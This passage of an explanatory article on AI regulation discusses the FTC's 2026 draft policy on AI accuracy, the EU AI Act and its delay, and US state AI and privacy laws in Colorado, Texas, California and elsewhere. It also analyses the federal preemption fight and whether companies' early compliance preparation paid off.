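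The argument about state law looks weakest. If disclosure is enough to prevent deception, a company can adjust its model to satisfy a state, tell its customers, and obey both state and federal law. Sayyed (2026) and Moriarty both make this point, though Sayyed's comment accepts parts of the draft. The ACLU adds that courts decide such conflicts one state law at a time and don't simply accept an agency's view.

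At the end of August 2026, a month after comments closed, the Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as proposed. Even a final version would create no new duties. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) describes a policy statement as normally the least binding form of agency guidance, so it would explain how the FTC interprets Section 5, much as the staff post did in 2021.

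### What a company should keep

Much of the same paperwork helps under both positions. A company should keep the test that supports each public claim about its AI, since the FTC has sued over unsupported claims under both administrations. It should record where its training data came from and what people agreed to, which is what Everalbum would have needed. It should also measure accuracy before launch and after each update, with separate results for each group. The staff wanted such tests in 2021 to catch discrimination, and under the 2026 draft the results also help show that a product is as accurate as the company says.

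The draft adds one kind of record that the 2021 post didn't mention. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026) suggests that companies document the goals a model has to balance and any decisions to steer it towards one of them. Deployers may need these records too, because Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) warns that the risk extends to customers who fine-tune a model (train it further for their own purposes).

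The two positions can conflict when a company changes a model to narrow a gap between groups. Removing commuting distance in the earlier hiring example should be safe under both, because it narrowed the gap without making the tool worse at finding good employees. But suppose the company had instead dropped a factor that slightly predicted performance, such as unbroken employment, and kept advertising the tool as a way to find the best candidates. Leaving the gap alone would have been a risk under the 2021 post, but closing it without saying so is a risk under the 2026 draft.

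Disclosure would satisfy the FTC, although Arnold & Porter says it is unclear whether a general statement about complying with anti-discrimination law would be enough. But a notice that satisfied the FTC might become evidence against an employer under Title VII, because the Office of Legal Counsel objects to changes meant to alter the racial balance. A company would do well to look first for changes that both improve accuracy and narrow the gap between groups, starting with any group that its training data underrepresent.

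## Which AI laws arrived in the EU and the US states

The FTC could act on AI in 2021 because Congress had given it the powers long before. Burt also expected new laws, and the EU and several US states have since passed some. But lawmakers postponed or repealed some of the most demanding rules before companies had to comply with them.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems by risk. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities. It put heavy duties on high-risk systems, which were those used for listed sensitive purposes such as hiring and credit. It required companies to tell people when they were dealing with a chatbot, and it put no new duties on most other systems. The final Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 according to the law firm Cooley, keeps these tiers.

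Both versions require the builder of a high-risk system to manage its risks as long as it is in use. The builder must also check the training data, write technical documentation, make human oversight possible and test for accuracy. This is close to the procedure Burt recommends, except that independent review is rare. Most builders of stand-alone high-risk systems can certify their own compliance. Outside bodies mainly check some biometric systems, and products that already needed outside review.

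The final Act requires more of some deployers than the proposal did. Public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance must assess how a system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. A bank therefore needs an assessment for its credit model, but an ordinary private employer doesn't need one for a hiring tool. The Act also added rules for general-purpose models, such as those that power today's chatbots.

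The highest fine rose from 6 to 7 percent of a company's worldwide sales, but it now applies only to banned practices. For most breaches of the high-risk duties, including breaches by deployers, the maximum fell from 4 to 3 percent. For large companies, a fixed amount in euros applies instead if it is higher.

The duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The technical standards that companies needed were running late, and the EU postponed the duties in an amendment called the Digital Omnibus. The amendment appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the deadline, which the Spanish law firm Garrigues called the very last minute. Stand-alone systems, including those for hiring and credit, now have until 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. AI built into regulated products such as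 medical devices has until 2 August 2028.

A company that began preparing when the Commission published its proposal will therefore wait about six years and seven months for the first set of duties and seven years and three months for the second.

The Act's original bans have applied since February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. The Omnibus added two bans that took effect on 2 December 2026. National Law Review calls it a mistake to read the amendment as a broad pause. But a typical deployer doesn't build general-purpose models or run banned systems, so the Omnibus has delayed most of its expensive work.

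### State privacy laws

Some US companies had to write assessments much sooner, under privacy laws that hardly mention AI. Virginia's Consumer Data Protection Act, which the governor signed about two months before Burt's article appeared, took effect in January 2023. It requires an assessment when a company profiles people in ways that create a foreseeable risk of unfair treatment or unlawful disparate impact. The company must weigh the benefits against the risks, given the safeguards it can use, which is very close to the two-part core of Burt's advice.

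The Virginia law also supports his claim that one assessment can serve several regulators. It lets a company reuse an assessment it wrote for another law if the scope and effect are reasonably comparable. Several other states copied this provision.

However, the law doesn't protect people acting as employees or job applicants, and it exempts banks subject to federal financial-privacy law. So neither the hiring tool described earlier nor a bank's credit model would need an assessment under it.

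Colorado's privacy law, in force since July 2023, also excludes job applicants, but its rules are stricter about repeating assessments. A company that uses profiling to help make decisions that seriously affect people must update its assessment at least once a year and check again for disparate impact.

### Colorado's AI law

Colorado went further in May 2024 with the first broad state law on high-risk AI. It would have required deployers to run a risk-management programme and to complete an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of a substantial change to the system. Following NIST's framework would have helped companies defend themselves. The law came closer than any other state's to making Burt's advice compulsory, but it didn't require an independent review.

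The law was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. After heavy lobbying by technology companies, legislators moved the date to 30 June 2026 in a special session in August 2025, according to Mondaq. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the law, and the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. The department argued that a duty to prevent unequal outcomes forces companies to discriminate by race and sex, Proskauer reports. The state, xAI and the department then jointly asked the court to suspend the deadlines because the legislature might change the law. The judge agreed and protected companies from penalties in the meantime (Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*).

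The governor, Jared Polis, signed a replacement on 14 May, 47 days before the old law would have started. It covers automated tools that materially influence consequential decisions about people. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes its focus as transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that the replacement drops the impact assessments and the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Human review here means that a person reconsiders a decision about an individual, not that someone independent checks the whole system. An applicant who appeals may get a fair hearing while the tool continues to reject similar applicants who don't appeal.

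The new law applies from 1 January 2027, and the attorney general has to adopt rules on disclosure by that date. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) that xAI's suit could still delay the law. The suit's current status is unclear.

### Texas and California

Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, bans a short list of intentional harms, including using AI to discriminate unlawfully. Unequal results alone don't prove intent. Private companies don't have to write assessments, but the attorney general can demand a description of a system's purpose, data, known limits and monitoring. A company has a defence if it finds its own violation through testing, or through internal review while following NIST's guidance or a similar framework. So Texas rewards roughly the work that Burt recommends, but doesn't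 require it.

California's privacy agency finished rules in September 2025 for businesses that use automated technology in significant decisions about matters such as jobs, credit, housing and healthcare. A business must assess the risks before it starts a new use, and has until the end of 2027 to assess existing uses. It must review each assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change. From 2027, it must also tell people before it uses such a tool on them and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

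Unlike Virginia's law, these rules protect job applicants, but they cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. They probably cover the hiring tool in the earlier example, because recruiters never see the people it screens out.

California's civil-rights regulator added employment rules in October 2025. Employers must keep data from automated hiring tools for four years. A court hearing a discrimination claim can consider whether the employer tested for bias, so a lack of testing may count against the employer.

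| Rules for deployers | When they apply | Written assessment | Independent review | Repeated review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | December 2027 or August 2028 | Some deployers | Rarely | Yes, through monitoring |
| Virginia privacy law | Since January 2023 | Yes, for risky profiling | No | No fixed schedule |
| Colorado privacy law | Since July 2023 | Yes, for risky profiling | No | Yearly for serious decisions |
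| Colorado AI law of 2024 | Never took effect | Yes | No | Yearly |
| Colorado AI law of 2026 | January 2027 | No | No | No |
| Texas AI law | Since January 2026 | No, but it helps a defence | No | No |
| California privacy rules | Since January 2026, in stages | Yes | No | Every three years and after material changes |

Lawmakers have adopted independent review less than any other part of Burt's advice. The clearest example of such a requirement for deployers comes from New York City. Since July 2023, employers there have needed an independent bias audit, no more than a year old, before they use an automated tool to screen candidates.

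### Laws on frontier developers

Three states have also passed laws on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general models. These laws deal with catastrophic risks and place no duties on a bank or hospital that merely uses such a model.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, and to review it every year. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which starts in January 2027, also requires published safety frameworks but allows only 72 hours for incident reports, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 starts the same month and requires annual outside audits from 2028. It is the first state law to require them of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier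 AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

Deployers may benefit indirectly, because they will have more information about the models they buy. But Burt's warning about companies that review the model and ignore how it is used also applies here, because an audit of catastrophic risks won't show whether a recruiter's chatbot treats older applicants fairly.

### Burt's forecasts and the fight over preemption

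Congress came close to stopping most of these state laws. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing AI-specific laws for ten years. Burt (2025), in *Understanding the "Big Beautiful Bill's" Impact on AI Liabilities*, called this a "huge, huge setback" for the states but thought it would change less than it seemed. Federal laws on discrimination and deceptive business practices would still apply, as would state laws that don't single out AI. An AI agent that buys something or contacts a customer has to follow the same law as a person doing the same job, so the exemption for these general state laws would matter more as agents spread.

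The argument is sound about liability but less reassuring about preparation, because general laws usually punish the harm and seldom require a company to write an assessment beforehand. A ban on AI-specific laws would have left companies with much of the legal risk while removing some of the rules that make them look for it early.

Burt's argument was never tested, because the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the ban, on an amendment from Republican Marsha Blackburn and Democrat Maria Cantwell (Mintz's *Senate Strikes 10-Year State Law Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill*). A five-year compromise tied to federal broadband money had also failed. It would have exempted general laws only if they placed no undue or disproportionate burden on AI, which might have weakened the exemption Burt relied on.

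President Trump then turned to an executive order instead, directing the Justice Department, the FTC and other agencies on 11 December 2025 to act against state AI laws (Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues, 2025, *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*). A president generally can't displace state law by order, and LawAI, a legal research group, points out that this order contains no claim to do so. It relies on lawsuits, agency guidance and conditions on federal funding.

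On Red Clover Advisors' podcast, *She Said Privacy/He Said Security*, Burt was dismissive of the order and wished the administration good luck. He expected Congress to do nothing, as it had with privacy, and the states to produce a patchwork of laws. The episode is undated, but it probably appeared between mid-December 2025 and late August 2026, because it must come after the order and is missing from the podcast's episode list for 27 August to 29 October 2026. Burt was therefore probably forecasting only months ahead.

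So far he has been right about Congress. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That wording seems to threaten the frontier laws more than the rules for deployers. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Neither draft appears to have become law by early December.

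The courts haven't settled the matter either. In Colorado, the Justice Department argued that the law violated equal protection, but the legislature replaced it before a court ruled. In Minnesota, xAI challenged a ban on AI tools that create fake nude images, again with the department's support. On 4 September a federal judge refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had shown no irreparable harm. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that the judge didn't discuss whether xAI was likely to win, and that xAI has appealed. The company's case rests on free speech, so even a final ruling may barely address preemption.

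The patchwork of state laws exists too, but Burt seems to have underestimated how federal pressure could shrink it. Colorado repealed the state law closest to his advice weeks after the Justice Department joined the case against it. Federal pressure doesn't fully explain the repeal, since the state's legislators had been trying to revise the law since 2024. Axios' *Colorado bucks Trump's AI order* (2025) reports that Governor Polis had at first supported a federal moratorium. Still, although an executive order can't repeal a state law, it may give a hesitant legislature another reason to do so.

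In M13's *Meet LuminosAI*, an article by an investor in Burt's company, he takes Texas's involvement as a sign that AI is less partisan than privacy. This is weak evidence, because Texas and several other Republican states have passed general privacy laws too. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote is a better sign that resistance to federal preemption crosses party lines.

### Whether early preparation was wasted

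A company that reviewed its hiring tool every April from 2021, only to prepare for the EU's high-risk duties, would complete seven reviews before those duties apply in December 2027. The first review would probably be useless by then, because the model and its data would have changed. Starting in 2026 would have been enough and would have cost much less.

Burt's advice is harder to defend in Colorado, because companies there prepared for a law that never took effect. In its analysis of the executive order, the law firm Clark Hill said that a company that stopped preparing risked penalties if the law survived, while one that continued might waste its money. Companies that continued paid for annual assessment procedures that the new law doesn't require.

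The hiring tool carried legal risk even while the company waited, because Title VII applied throughout. A test that revealed a gap between groups in 2021 could have prevented a lawsuit in 2022. The company could also reuse a list of AI uses, test results by group and a dated record of changes to help with California's risk assessments, a defence in Texas and the records that Colorado's new law requires.

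This reply is convincing for hiring, lending and other decisions that older laws already cover. It is much less convincing for a low-risk use, such as a tool that summarises meetings, where a company that waited probably lost nothing. It also doesn't justify paperwork that only one law requires, such as the EU's technical file or procedures built around Colorado's old deadlines. A company can reasonably start testing its riskiest uses before any new law passes, and leave the paperwork until the deadline is firm. But it can't always tell when a deadline is firm, since the EU moved its own only nine days before it.
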